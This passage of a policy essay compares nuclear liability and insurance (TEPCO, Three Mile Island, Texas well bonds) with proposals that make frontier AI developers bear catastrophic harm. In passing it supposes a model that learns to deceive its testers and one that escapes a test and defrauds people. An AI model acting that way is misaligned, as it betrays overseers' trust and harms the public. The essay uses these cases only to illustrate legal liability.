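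An invented example shows how large that part can be. Suppose a company has ¥10 trillion of assets, funded by ¥2 trillion from its owners and ¥8 trillion from lenders, and causes an accident that costs ¥12 trillion. In bankruptcy, lenders and victims together claim ¥20 trillion from ¥10 trillion of assets. If they rank equally, each group gets back half of what it is owed. The table compares this with a rescue and with a third arrangement, in which the state pays the victims in full, takes over their claims, and lets the company go bankrupt.

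| Who loses (¥ trillion) | Bankruptcy, no state help | Rescue of the company | State pays victims, company goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 2 | Up to 2 | 2 |
| Lenders | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Taxpayers and customers | 0 | At least 10 | 6 |
| Victims | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The company's owners and lenders lose ¥6 trillion in either kind of bankruptcy but at most ¥2 trillion in a rescue. Lenders bear most of the difference. Lenders who expect to lose money in an accident have a reason to ask about seawalls before they lend, and to charge a careless company more. The rescue of TEPCO gave them less reason to do so.

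In the last column, the victims are paid as fully as in a rescue. Paying victims and rescuing the company are therefore separate decisions, although section 16 of the 1961 Act combines them by sending the state's help through the operator. Japan had already tried paying victims directly on a small scale in September 2011, when the government paid some of them and took over their claims.

Japan had good reasons not to let TEPCO go bankrupt. The company supplies an area with about 30% of Japan's electricity demand, and it had to keep control of three melted reactors. A bankruptcy might also have frightened lenders to Japan's other utilities when those utilities needed to buy more fuel. These are stronger reasons against closing the company than against cutting its debts, since a court can reduce a company's debts while it keeps running, as happened with Japan Airlines in 2010.

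The state also had a reason to bear some of the cost. The 2011 law refers to its "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power. If the government encouraged companies to build reactors and then regulated them badly, making it pay partly charges a party that helped create the risk. But taxpayers and electricity customers pay the bill, not the officials who made those decisions. The amount also doesn't depend on how badly the government regulated, since the courts have held that it owes nothing for that.

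## How operators and insurers behaved

American companies have run reactors under compulsory liability insurance since 1957. In the first 43 years their insurers paid $151 million in claims, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act*. Nearly half of that was for one accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### What Three Mile Island cost the insurers and the owner

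On 28 March 1979 a cooling pump stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The operators did not know that the valves for the backup pumps were shut. A relief valve then stuck open, and so much water escaped that part of the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped the site, but the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Nearly 200,000 people left the area.

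The insurers' representatives arrived the next day. They opened a local office on 31 March, paid out almost $12,000 that day, and had advanced money to 2,400 people by 2 April. About 3,170 claimants eventually received $1.2 million for evacuation costs, or about $380 each, and 636 people received $92,000 for lost wages. The insurers asked families to return unspent money, and several thousand dollars came back, according to the NRC.

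The other claims took much longer. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Most businesses received two weeks' gross profits, according to Winston & Strawn's *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013), a law firm's presentation. In 1985 the insurers paid $14.25 million to 280 people who claimed injury or emotional distress, although nobody had substantiated any damage to health. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Winston & Strawn divide the insurers' total bill as follows:

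| What the insurers paid for | Amount (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Settling the class actions | $34 million |
| Lawyers and other costs of litigation | $29 million |
| Research on residents' health | $5 million |
| Expenses of people who evacuated | $1 million |
| Settlements outside the class actions | $1 million |
| All payments | $71 million |

Payments came to about half of the plant's $140 million of insurance, and 41% of the money paid went to legal expenses. Winston & Strawn conclude that the liability scheme "worked as intended", which is fair for an accident that did very little off-site damage.

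Cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost $975 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid to the public. Property insurance covered $300 million and electricity customers paid about $125 million. Research funding covered some of the remaining $550 million, and the owner's shareholders paid the rest. The owner also lost the reactor itself after three months of commercial operation, and the undamaged reactor beside it did not restart until 1985.

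The owner would have suffered all of these losses even without any liability law. Its liability insurers paid all the compensation that the public received, so other operators mainly learned about the financial risk to their own plants. After the accident, the NRC required companies to carry property insurance because it feared that they could not afford such a clean-up.

### Inspections by insurers and by the industry

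Two insurers have a direct interest in how safely US reactors run. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells the liability policies, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the utilities own, sells the property insurance. Trout, drawing on a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel, reports that ANI's engineers inspect plants regularly and send their findings and recommendations to the owners. ANI cannot set prices from past claims alone, because there have been too few, so its staff also analyze how accidents could happen.

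NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in December 1979, nine months after the accident. INPO also inspects plants, and it passes on good practice from each company to the others. It can put pressure on managers too. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 book on INPO in which a utility had ignored the institute's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

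An insurer can also reward a good inspection with a lower premium. Trout describes the membership condition but does not report how much INPO's ratings change what a company pays. For liability insurance, the discount could not be large. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 20% discount for excellent safety would save about $220,000. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns that in less than six hours. Refusing to insure a plant would be a much stronger threat, since a large reactor cannot legally run without cover.

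In 2005 the liability pool kept about a third of the risk on each policy and passed the rest to insurers around the world. At that ratio, it would lose about $167 million if an accident used up a $500 million policy.

The timing of INPO's creation is evidence against giving liability most of the credit. The industry created INPO after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, but when the accident happened, insurers already covered the plant and operators had shared liability for four years, at that time up to $5 million per reactor.

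The accident also reduced public support for nuclear power, which fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article in Live Science. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of NRC regulation. State regulators also began to reject more of the operating costs that utilities wanted to charge their customers. Trout attributes the success of the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. The mutual insurer contributed by making INPO membership a condition of cover, so no operator could easily stay out.

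INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's because both began working on the same problems at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the NRC and the industry each improved their sharing of operating experience after 1979. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studies the fall in the risk of unplanned outages after the accident and connects it with NRC-led safety efforts.

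Some separate evidence suggests that the regulator improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares US reactors by how long the NRC took to review their operating licences. Reactors with longer reviews later reported fewer safety events, even after a large number of controls. Review times were not random, though, so something about the plants or their owners could still explain part of the difference.

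### Counting small events instead of disasters

All of this research has to use minor events because severe accidents are too rare to compare. Suppose good insurance halved a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 100,000 reactor-years with the insurance and another 100,000 without it, we would expect five accidents with it and ten without, and even that gap could be chance. The US fleet would take more than 2,000 years to accumulate that many reactor-years. One of the larger data sets, in *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, has more than 25,000 monthly reports from 101 US reactors. That is about 2,100 reactor-years, in which we would expect 0.2 severe accidents at the 1 in 10,000 rate.

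Researchers therefore track emergency shutdowns, fires, violations and workers' radiation doses. Emergency shutdowns are especially worth tracking because they put extreme stress on a plant's equipment, which makes a serious accident more likely. The Three Mile Island accident began when a pump stopped.

One problem is that companies report many of these events themselves. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, studied more than 19,000 events that France's nuclear operator reported between 1997 and 2015. They warn that managers can fail to notice or report an event, so they restricted their analysis to types of event that managers could not miss. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French plants made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care. A closely monitored plant can therefore report more events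 and look less safe even though its safety has not changed.

Counts of small events also leave out some causes of disaster. A plant with a low seawall can run for decades with few shutdowns until a tsunami arrives. A manager who loses money whenever the reactor stops has a reason to maintain it well, but also to put off a shutdown that safety requires. The better maintenance would show up in the counts, but the delay might not.

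### Reactors sold to private owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. The other half stayed with utilities whose prices the states still set based on their costs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

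Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing how safety changed at the two groups of reactors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both groups had one emergency shutdown per reactor a year before the sales, and afterwards the sold reactors had 0.5 and the others 0.7. The study would attribute a drop of 0.3 to industry-wide improvements and the remaining 0.2 to the sale. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the groups, such as the type of reactor, and trends that affected all reactors.

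Safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports falls in emergency shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. She calls the estimates noisy because such events are infrequent, and describes the sold plants' record as better "if anything". The sold plants also ran more, which would normally give more chances for something to go wrong. Earlier work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the plants' output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total, about what five large reactors produce.

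Hausman's explanation is lost revenue. An independent company loses profit every day its reactor is shut, whereas a utility with regulated prices can recover much of the cost from customers. Both groups had the same liability cap and insurance rules, so the study can test whether owners respond to losses at their own plant but not whether liability makes them more careful. Hausman says that limited liability gives operators too little reason to be safe. She adds that her result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut unsafe plants and might not hold for a plant about to close.

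The size of the improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in this research's data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they used only pre-2008 data or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal. Neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe, but these events are so rare that an insignificant result could hide a modest change in either direction.

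### Compulsory bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

The best evidence that compulsory cover changes behaviour comes from the oil and gas industry. Companies must seal their wells when the wells stop producing, because unsealed wells can leak methane and pollute groundwater. Many small companies went bankrupt or disappeared without doing so, leaving "orphan wells". In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every company to hold a bond or similar guarantee that would pay for environmental damage if the company did not.

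Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by using its staggered rollout. Each company needed a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose to delay. In June 2002, for example, some companies had bonds and otherwise similar ones did not yet. The data cover about 8,200 companies that produced oil or gas between 1996 and 2002. The results below come mostly from the paper's online appendix.

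| Outcome | Effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in the first year | About 16%, instead of about 10% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per site, among companies that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

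The effects were concentrated among companies with the fewest assets. In the smallest fifth of companies, the share that left rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002, while in the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that violations by large companies barely changed. Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since large companies could already pay for the damage and small ones could not. Insurers priced bonds according to a company's finances and safety record, and the small companies with the worst records left. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production. Much of the gain therefore came from careless companies leaving, and only some from the others becoming more careful.

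Some of these results are more reliable than others. The staggered licence months give a strong test for output, and the number of companies leaving jumped in the year the law took effect. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the blowout result rests on statewide totals. He used Louisiana, which did not change its law, to check that a national trend had not caused the fall. The 51% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from about 5% to 97%. Texas changed other oil and gas rules at around the same time, but most of those changes were procedural.

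The bonds worked although they covered only part of the cost of sealing a well. From September 2004, one option was a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, according to the Texas House Research Organization. That comes to $10,000 for a 5,000-foot well, while sealing a well usually costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A modest requirement can evidently improve an industry's conduct if it gives insurers a reason to turn away the worst companies.

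Texas regulators still report more than 10,000 orphan wells, according to Mother Jones (2025), and IEEFA, an energy research institute, finds that the average cost of sealing them has risen rapidly. One reason may be that companies can sell a well before they have to pay to seal it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of well sales between 1992 and 2023 in four states, including Texas. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold to companies with low revenue. After the sale, these wells produced about as much as similar unsold wells, but their new owners were less likely to seal them.

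If a bond is smaller than the clean-up cost, an owner can still avoid liability by selling the risky asset to a company that cannot pay. The reactors in Hausman's study also changed owners, but they were very profitable, and their new owners needed them to keep running. An old reactor close to retirement would be more like an old well, and Hausman excluded such reactors from her conclusion.

### Is nuclear insurance a success story?

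Trout calls the nuclear industry's liability and insurance regime a "successful precedent". Three Mile Island supports him on paying claims. Evacuees received money within days, and the insurers did not withdraw afterwards. American Nuclear Insurers raised the largest policy it would sell to $160 million, an increase Winston & Strawn date to the year of the accident. But the accident does not show how the regime would handle claims a thousand times larger.

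The claim that insurance made reactors safer has much weaker support. No US reactor has had a severe off-site accident since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. If the odds of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in that time. If the odds were twice as high, the chance would still be 41%. The record is therefore consistent with insurers having halved the risk or having had no effect on it.

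The Texas results are better evidence, but they apply only partly to reactors. Texas had thousands of small companies, many with poor records, and insurers could improve the industry by refusing to cover the worst. The United States has a few dozen nuclear sites, and the NRC already decides who may run a reactor, so nuclear insurers have fewer bad companies to turn away. Any effect would have to come mostly from their inspections and from INPO, and nobody has measured that effect separately from the NRC's.

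A direct test of how insurance rules affect safety would compare reactors under similar regulators but different insurance rules. Every large US reactor has had the same insurance rules, so the comparison would have to be between countries. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, finds that US plants run much more reliably than plants in other highly developed economies, and that the change of ownership explains only part of the US improvement over time. The US combination of a mutual insurer, compulsory INPO membership and shared liability might explain some of the remaining difference. But these countries also differ in their regulators, electricity markets and reactor designs, and reliability is only a rough guide to the chance of a disaster.

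## Proposals to make AI developers bear catastrophic risk

When an AI model harms a stranger in the United States, the victim usually has to prove that a company was careless. The drafters of nuclear liability law thought victims of a reactor accident could rarely prove this. Some proposals would therefore make frontier AI developers pay for a catastrophe without proof of fault, while others would protect developers from claims unless they had been reckless.

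To compare the proposals, suppose a frontier AI model causes $100 billion of damage and its developer has $40 billion in assets and no insurance.

### What existing law offers

The Trump administration prefers to use existing liability law to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that this law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it didn't say what would happen to those that failed to do so.

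Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to make AI developers bear catastrophic risk. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Customers also influence what a model does, so developers and customers can blame each other.

Courts can demand more care than an industry usually takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one, so the court held that the tug's owner had breached its duty. Trout (2025) is less hopeful, writing that courts in practice compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If no AI developer tests for a certain danger, a court may not consider any of them careless for skipping the test.

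In the example, victims could collect up to $40 billion if they proved negligence and nothing if they failed.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at twelve months of the customer's fees, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million could recover at most $1 million. The cap does not bind people who never signed the contract.

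### Strict liability with a cap and compulsory insurance

Trout's 2024 paper follows nuclear law most closely. It proposes making frontier AI developers strictly liable for harm from a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as a power grid). A developer would therefore be strictly liable even for modest harm from a failure that almost became a catastrophe.

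Under Trout's proposal, only the developer would be liable. He relies on research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their models, especially as the models act more independently. Nuclear law instead holds the company that runs the reactor liable, not the one that built it. Trout's proposal suits harms that begin in training, such as when a model learns to deceive its testers. It is less suitable when a bank gives an AI agent unlimited access to its payment system, because the bank could prevent the harm cheaply but would owe outsiders nothing.

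Trout would require developers to insure their liability, partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe themselves. His other main reason is the winner's curse: the developer that most underestimates a risk is the most likely to take it. Suppose five developers could each earn $30 million from the same product, which would do $50 million of expected damage. They estimate the damage at $10 million, $25 million, $50 million, $80 million and $120 million. Only the two with the lowest estimates would release it. If an insurer charged either of them close to $50 million, the release would be unprofitable.

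A cap would limit the developer's liability. Trout proposes that the government reinsure or indemnify the risks that private insurers cannot cover, as it did for nuclear power.

### One insurer for a few developers

Trout set out the insurance duty in more detail in a 2025 article. By then he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI risks. He says AIUC did not fund the article, but the company could gain from a law that made insurance compulsory.

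Under Trout's proposal, only the few developers at the frontier would need insurance, and only for certain catastrophic risks. Each policy would be for about $2 billion or more, and insurers could not exclude dangers such as attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. Trout contrasts this with a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. He expects such a law to have little effect on safety, because insurers would compete for many small policies and exclude catastrophes if they could.

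He would also forbid developers to use a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its own parent. Google and Microsoft could otherwise insure themselves in name only, and nobody outside the company would check their estimate of the risk.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. That would be a fair price only if the insurers expected to pay out in full once every 10 to 17 years. He thinks nobody would sell cover above $500 million. He therefore proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, as US utilities did with NEIL, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers refused. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers.

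A mutual with so few members would be fragile at first. If five developers each paid $120 million a year, or 6% of a $2 billion coverage limit, the mutual would collect $1.2 billion in two years. One full claim would exceed that by $800 million. The mutual would need startup capital from its members, or reinsurance, to earn the high financial rating that Trout requires.

Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks. Trout replies that insurers can require particular precautions before selling a policy. They can also base premiums on easily measured things such as a company's size, which would make companies pay more as they deployed AI more widely. But two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if one took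 much more care, so only the insurer's conditions would reward care.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer could not. He bases the proposal on state funds that use money from other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers. In the example, the responsible developer would pay its $40 billion and its rivals would divide the other $60 billion in proportion to their risk. Rivals with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the rivals' combined risk would owe $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

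Unlike the US nuclear pool, Friedman's plan keeps all of the responsible company's assets at stake. It also has no fixed maximum, so one company's disaster could ruin several others. As a reference point for how bad an AI catastrophe could be, he mentions that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. A loss that large would exceed what all the developers could pay together.

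Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, and suggests measuring risk by a formula that includes computing power, model size and revenue from AI. All three inputs measure size, so a developer would owe less if it shrank but not if it doubled its safety staff. Taking more care would reduce what a developer owes only if regulators added something like safety audit results to the formula.

He expects the main benefit to be that rivals would watch each other. Each would lose money from another's failure, so they could agree on safety standards and share tools that prevent dangerous behaviour. Competition law might discourage such agreements, so he suggests an explicit exemption. The plan could also put domestic companies at a disadvantage if foreign developers stayed outside it.

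Friedman is not sure that the responsible company should have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its technology. He therefore considers having the rivals pay earlier, as a loan that the company repays. Japan made a similar choice when it kept TEPCO in business, which also protected TEPCO's lenders.

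Friedman's plan could create moral hazard, since each developer would know that others might pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that when a developer cannot pay, victims already bear the rest of the cost. His plan would move that cost to rivals, who have more power than victims to object beforehand. This answer is convincing if the developer loses everything before rivals pay, but weaker if rivals must pay before it is bankrupt and it keeps assets it would otherwise have lost.

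Friedman's plan also depends on other liability law, because rivals owe nothing until a court holds someone liable. If victims cannot prove negligence, the $60 billion never comes due.

### Public money above the industry's

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but wait for better data before putting it into effect. Private coverage would pay for about the first $500 million in losses, an industry pool would supply a sum in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. These layers come from a July 2026 report whose 37 co-authors include staff of AIUC and other insurers, as well as researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

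If the industry pool held $30 billion and the government paid the rest of the $100 billion, taxpayers would bear $69.5 billion. The private sums are close to those in nuclear liability, but the government's commitment is larger, because the Price-Anderson Act currently commits Congress only to consider paying for damage above the cap.

CSIS wants the law to define a qualifying disaster in advance by the type of model failure and the size of the losses, and to name an official who certifies it. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war. The two sides settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear it.

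The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. CSIS replies that if they are right, its backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a loss could exceed every policy even if insurers became willing to cover AI. If the $100 billion accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a free backstop would be worth about $70 million a year to the industry, even in years without an accident.

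Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, in the Georgia State University Law Review, proposes public insurance modelled on Price-Anderson, with its own pricing model and oversight. The insurance would cover much more than catastrophes, including harms from self-driving cars and from tools that estimate patients' risks. The case for public money is weaker for these harms. Cars, for example, crash often enough for insurers to learn what crashes cost, whereas a catastrophe might happen once or never.

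Trout warned in 2025 that a badly designed backstop would make developers much less careful. A good one would charge each developer the expected cost of the risk it left to the public, as a pollution tax does. He suggested that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help set the price, but thought they needed considerable work first.

### Liability without a cap

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability without a cap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His main concern is harm so large that no court could make anyone pay for it, such as human extinction. He would have courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident, so that the developer also pays for the larger risk it took at the same time.

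Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for. The expected damage is $10 million from the accident and $100 million from the disaster. Under ordinary liability, the developer would pay only for the accident. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer's expected liability would rise to $110 million, which equals the total expected damage.

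Under this proposal, a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not happen, and the size of the award would depend heavily on that estimate. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion, more than the developer in the first example could pay. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, so legislators might have to impose the charge in another form.

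The developer could also reduce its expected punitive damages without reducing the larger risk. If it halved the chance of the smaller accident and left the disaster as likely as before, those damages would fall by $50 million. Weil's method works best when the same precautions prevent both. A government premium of $100 million for the same risk would avoid this weakness and could be charged before any accident, but officials would need to make the same estimate in advance.

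The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* treats frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 people or serious injury to 500;
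- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill counts deaths and injuries over any twelve months and across all of a developer's models. A popular medical chatbot could therefore reach the threshold through a hundred separate deaths, although plaintiffs would have to prove that the chatbot caused them. Below the threshold, families would have to rely on existing law.

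If several frontier developers had worked on the model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Suppose one company trained a model, another improved it, and the model caused $10 billion in damage. The first company might have to pay all of it and then recover a share from the second. If the second was bankrupt, the first would bear the whole loss.

The bill would make companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This rule uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill does not define, so courts would have to decide what it covers.

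The institute's argument for strict liability is the one that the Paris drafters made. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, says that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. The bill exempts the developers' customers from this strict liability but leaves them liable under other laws, so the bank in the earlier example would still have a reason to limit its AI agent. The bill also voids contracts that make customers pay the developer's share.

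The proposal does not require insurance. If a developer with $40 billion caused $100 billion in harm, it would pay its $40 billion and victims would lose the other $60 billion. The institute says that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could absorb, but a $2 billion policy would still give victims another $2 billion and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer.

### Protection in exchange for safety measures

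*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing liability for developers that accept outside checks. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join every year. A certified developer would be immune from liability in tort, the law of compensation for harm, when other people misused its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm that its own systems caused without misuse, for example if a model escaped from a test and began to defraud people.

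Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he argues that a developer similarly cannot pay for everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. He also fears that one bad court ruling could delay American developers in their competition with China. Lawsuits are also expensive, since only about half of the money goes to victims.

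Ball's own proposal weakens the telephone comparison, because he lists watching for illicit requests among the safeguards that developers could adopt. A developer that can recognize and refuse a request for help with a weapon has more control over misuse than a telephone company does. It loses this control once it publishes the model's weights, which supports his worry that liability would fall hardest on open models.

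Under Ball's plan, if a criminal used a certified model to cause the $100 billion of damage, victims could sue only the criminal, who probably could not pay. Nuclear operators, by contrast, normally have to pay after a terrorist attack. Developers' immunity would leave certification as their main reason to prevent misuse. They would choose among competing certifiers, and each certifier would want to keep its customers. Ball would let the government withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, so the plan depends on officials noticing lax audits before a disaster.

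Kierans and colleagues also want federal certification, and they suggest that a liability cap could persuade developers to accept it voluntarily. They cite the Price-Anderson Act as evidence. But US reactor operators need a licence and must obey the NRC's safety rules anyway, so the Act doesn't show that a cap persuades companies to accept safety rules voluntarily. Unlike Ball, the researchers would keep developers responsible for harm from misuse.

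Illinois considered a simpler exchange in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A developer would owe nothing for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making certain agreements with a federal agency. The harms included death or serious injury to at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

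The Illinois bill's thresholds are almost the same as the Future of Life Institute's, but their effect would have been the opposite. Once a disaster was large enough, the institute would stop requiring victims to prove negligence, while the bill would have required them to prove recklessness. A careless developer could have owed compensation for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. Courts would also find it hard to define recklessness in AI development, as the Paris Convention's drafters feared they would with gross negligence at reactors.

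OpenAI testified in support of the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, said his group's poll had found 90% of people in Illinois against exempting AI companies from liability, according to *It's just a bill* (2026), a post on the Illinois politics blog Capitol Fax. In May, OpenAI told state senators that it did not support the liability protection. It said some people had mistaken its silence on that part of the bill for approval, according to a later Capitol Fax post.

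OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. A rival proposal, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May and had not voted to pass it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July Illinois adopted a frontier AI law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

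### Whether to cap developers' liability

The table compares the main terms of seven proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Fault that victims must prove | Cap | Insurance | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Actual or near catastrophe | None | Yes | Compulsory | Government, for uninsurable risks |
| Trout, 2025 | Listed catastrophic risks | Preferably none | Optional | Compulsory, about $2 billion or more | Developer, then victims or government |
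| Friedman | Damages that one developer cannot pay | Depends on other law | No | Optional | Other developers |
| CSIS | Certified failure of an AI model | Depends on other law | Not specified | About $500 million of private money | Industry pool, then government |
| Future of Life Institute | 100 deaths, $1 billion of damage or similar | None | No | Not required | Victims |
| Ball | Misuse of a certified developer's model | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit | No | Not required | Whoever misused it, then victims |
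| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of damage or similar | Recklessness or intent | No | Not required | Victims |

The argument about caps is easier to judge with a formula. If a court holds a developer liable, victims receive the smallest of the following amounts: the damage, the cap, and the developer's assets plus its insurance. In the $100 billion example, a $2 billion policy gives these results:

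| Cap | Victims receive |
|---|---|
| None | $42 billion |
| $200 billion | $42 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion |

A cap can only reduce what victims get, because the insurance adds $2 billion with or without a cap above it.

Trout (2024) argues that without a cap on liability, premiums would be prohibitive because the risks are so large and uncertain. But every policy has its own limit. An insurer that sells $2 billion of cover can lose at most $2 billion, even if the developer owes $100 billion. Trout's argument therefore applies only if the law makes developers insure everything they might owe. Lawmakers could instead limit the compulsory insurance and leave liability itself unlimited, as Germany and Japan do for reactors.

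**Bankruptcy already limits liability.** Critics say a cap removes the incentive to be careful that liability is meant to create. Trout replies that a company can never lose more than it has, so he would set the cap well above that and add compulsory insurance. This answers the objection, but a cap that high would have almost no effect. A lower cap would mostly benefit the richest companies. With a $20 billion cap, a start-up worth $5 billion could still lose everything, while a company worth $500 billion would risk only 4% of its value.

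Even under unlimited liability, a developer can pay only what it has. Supporters of a cap can say this about the Future of Life Institute's bill, because a developer with $40 billion will not pay $100 billion whatever the law says. The shortfall is a good reason to add insurance or payments from rivals, but it does not justify a cap, which would leave the shortfall in place and could make it larger.

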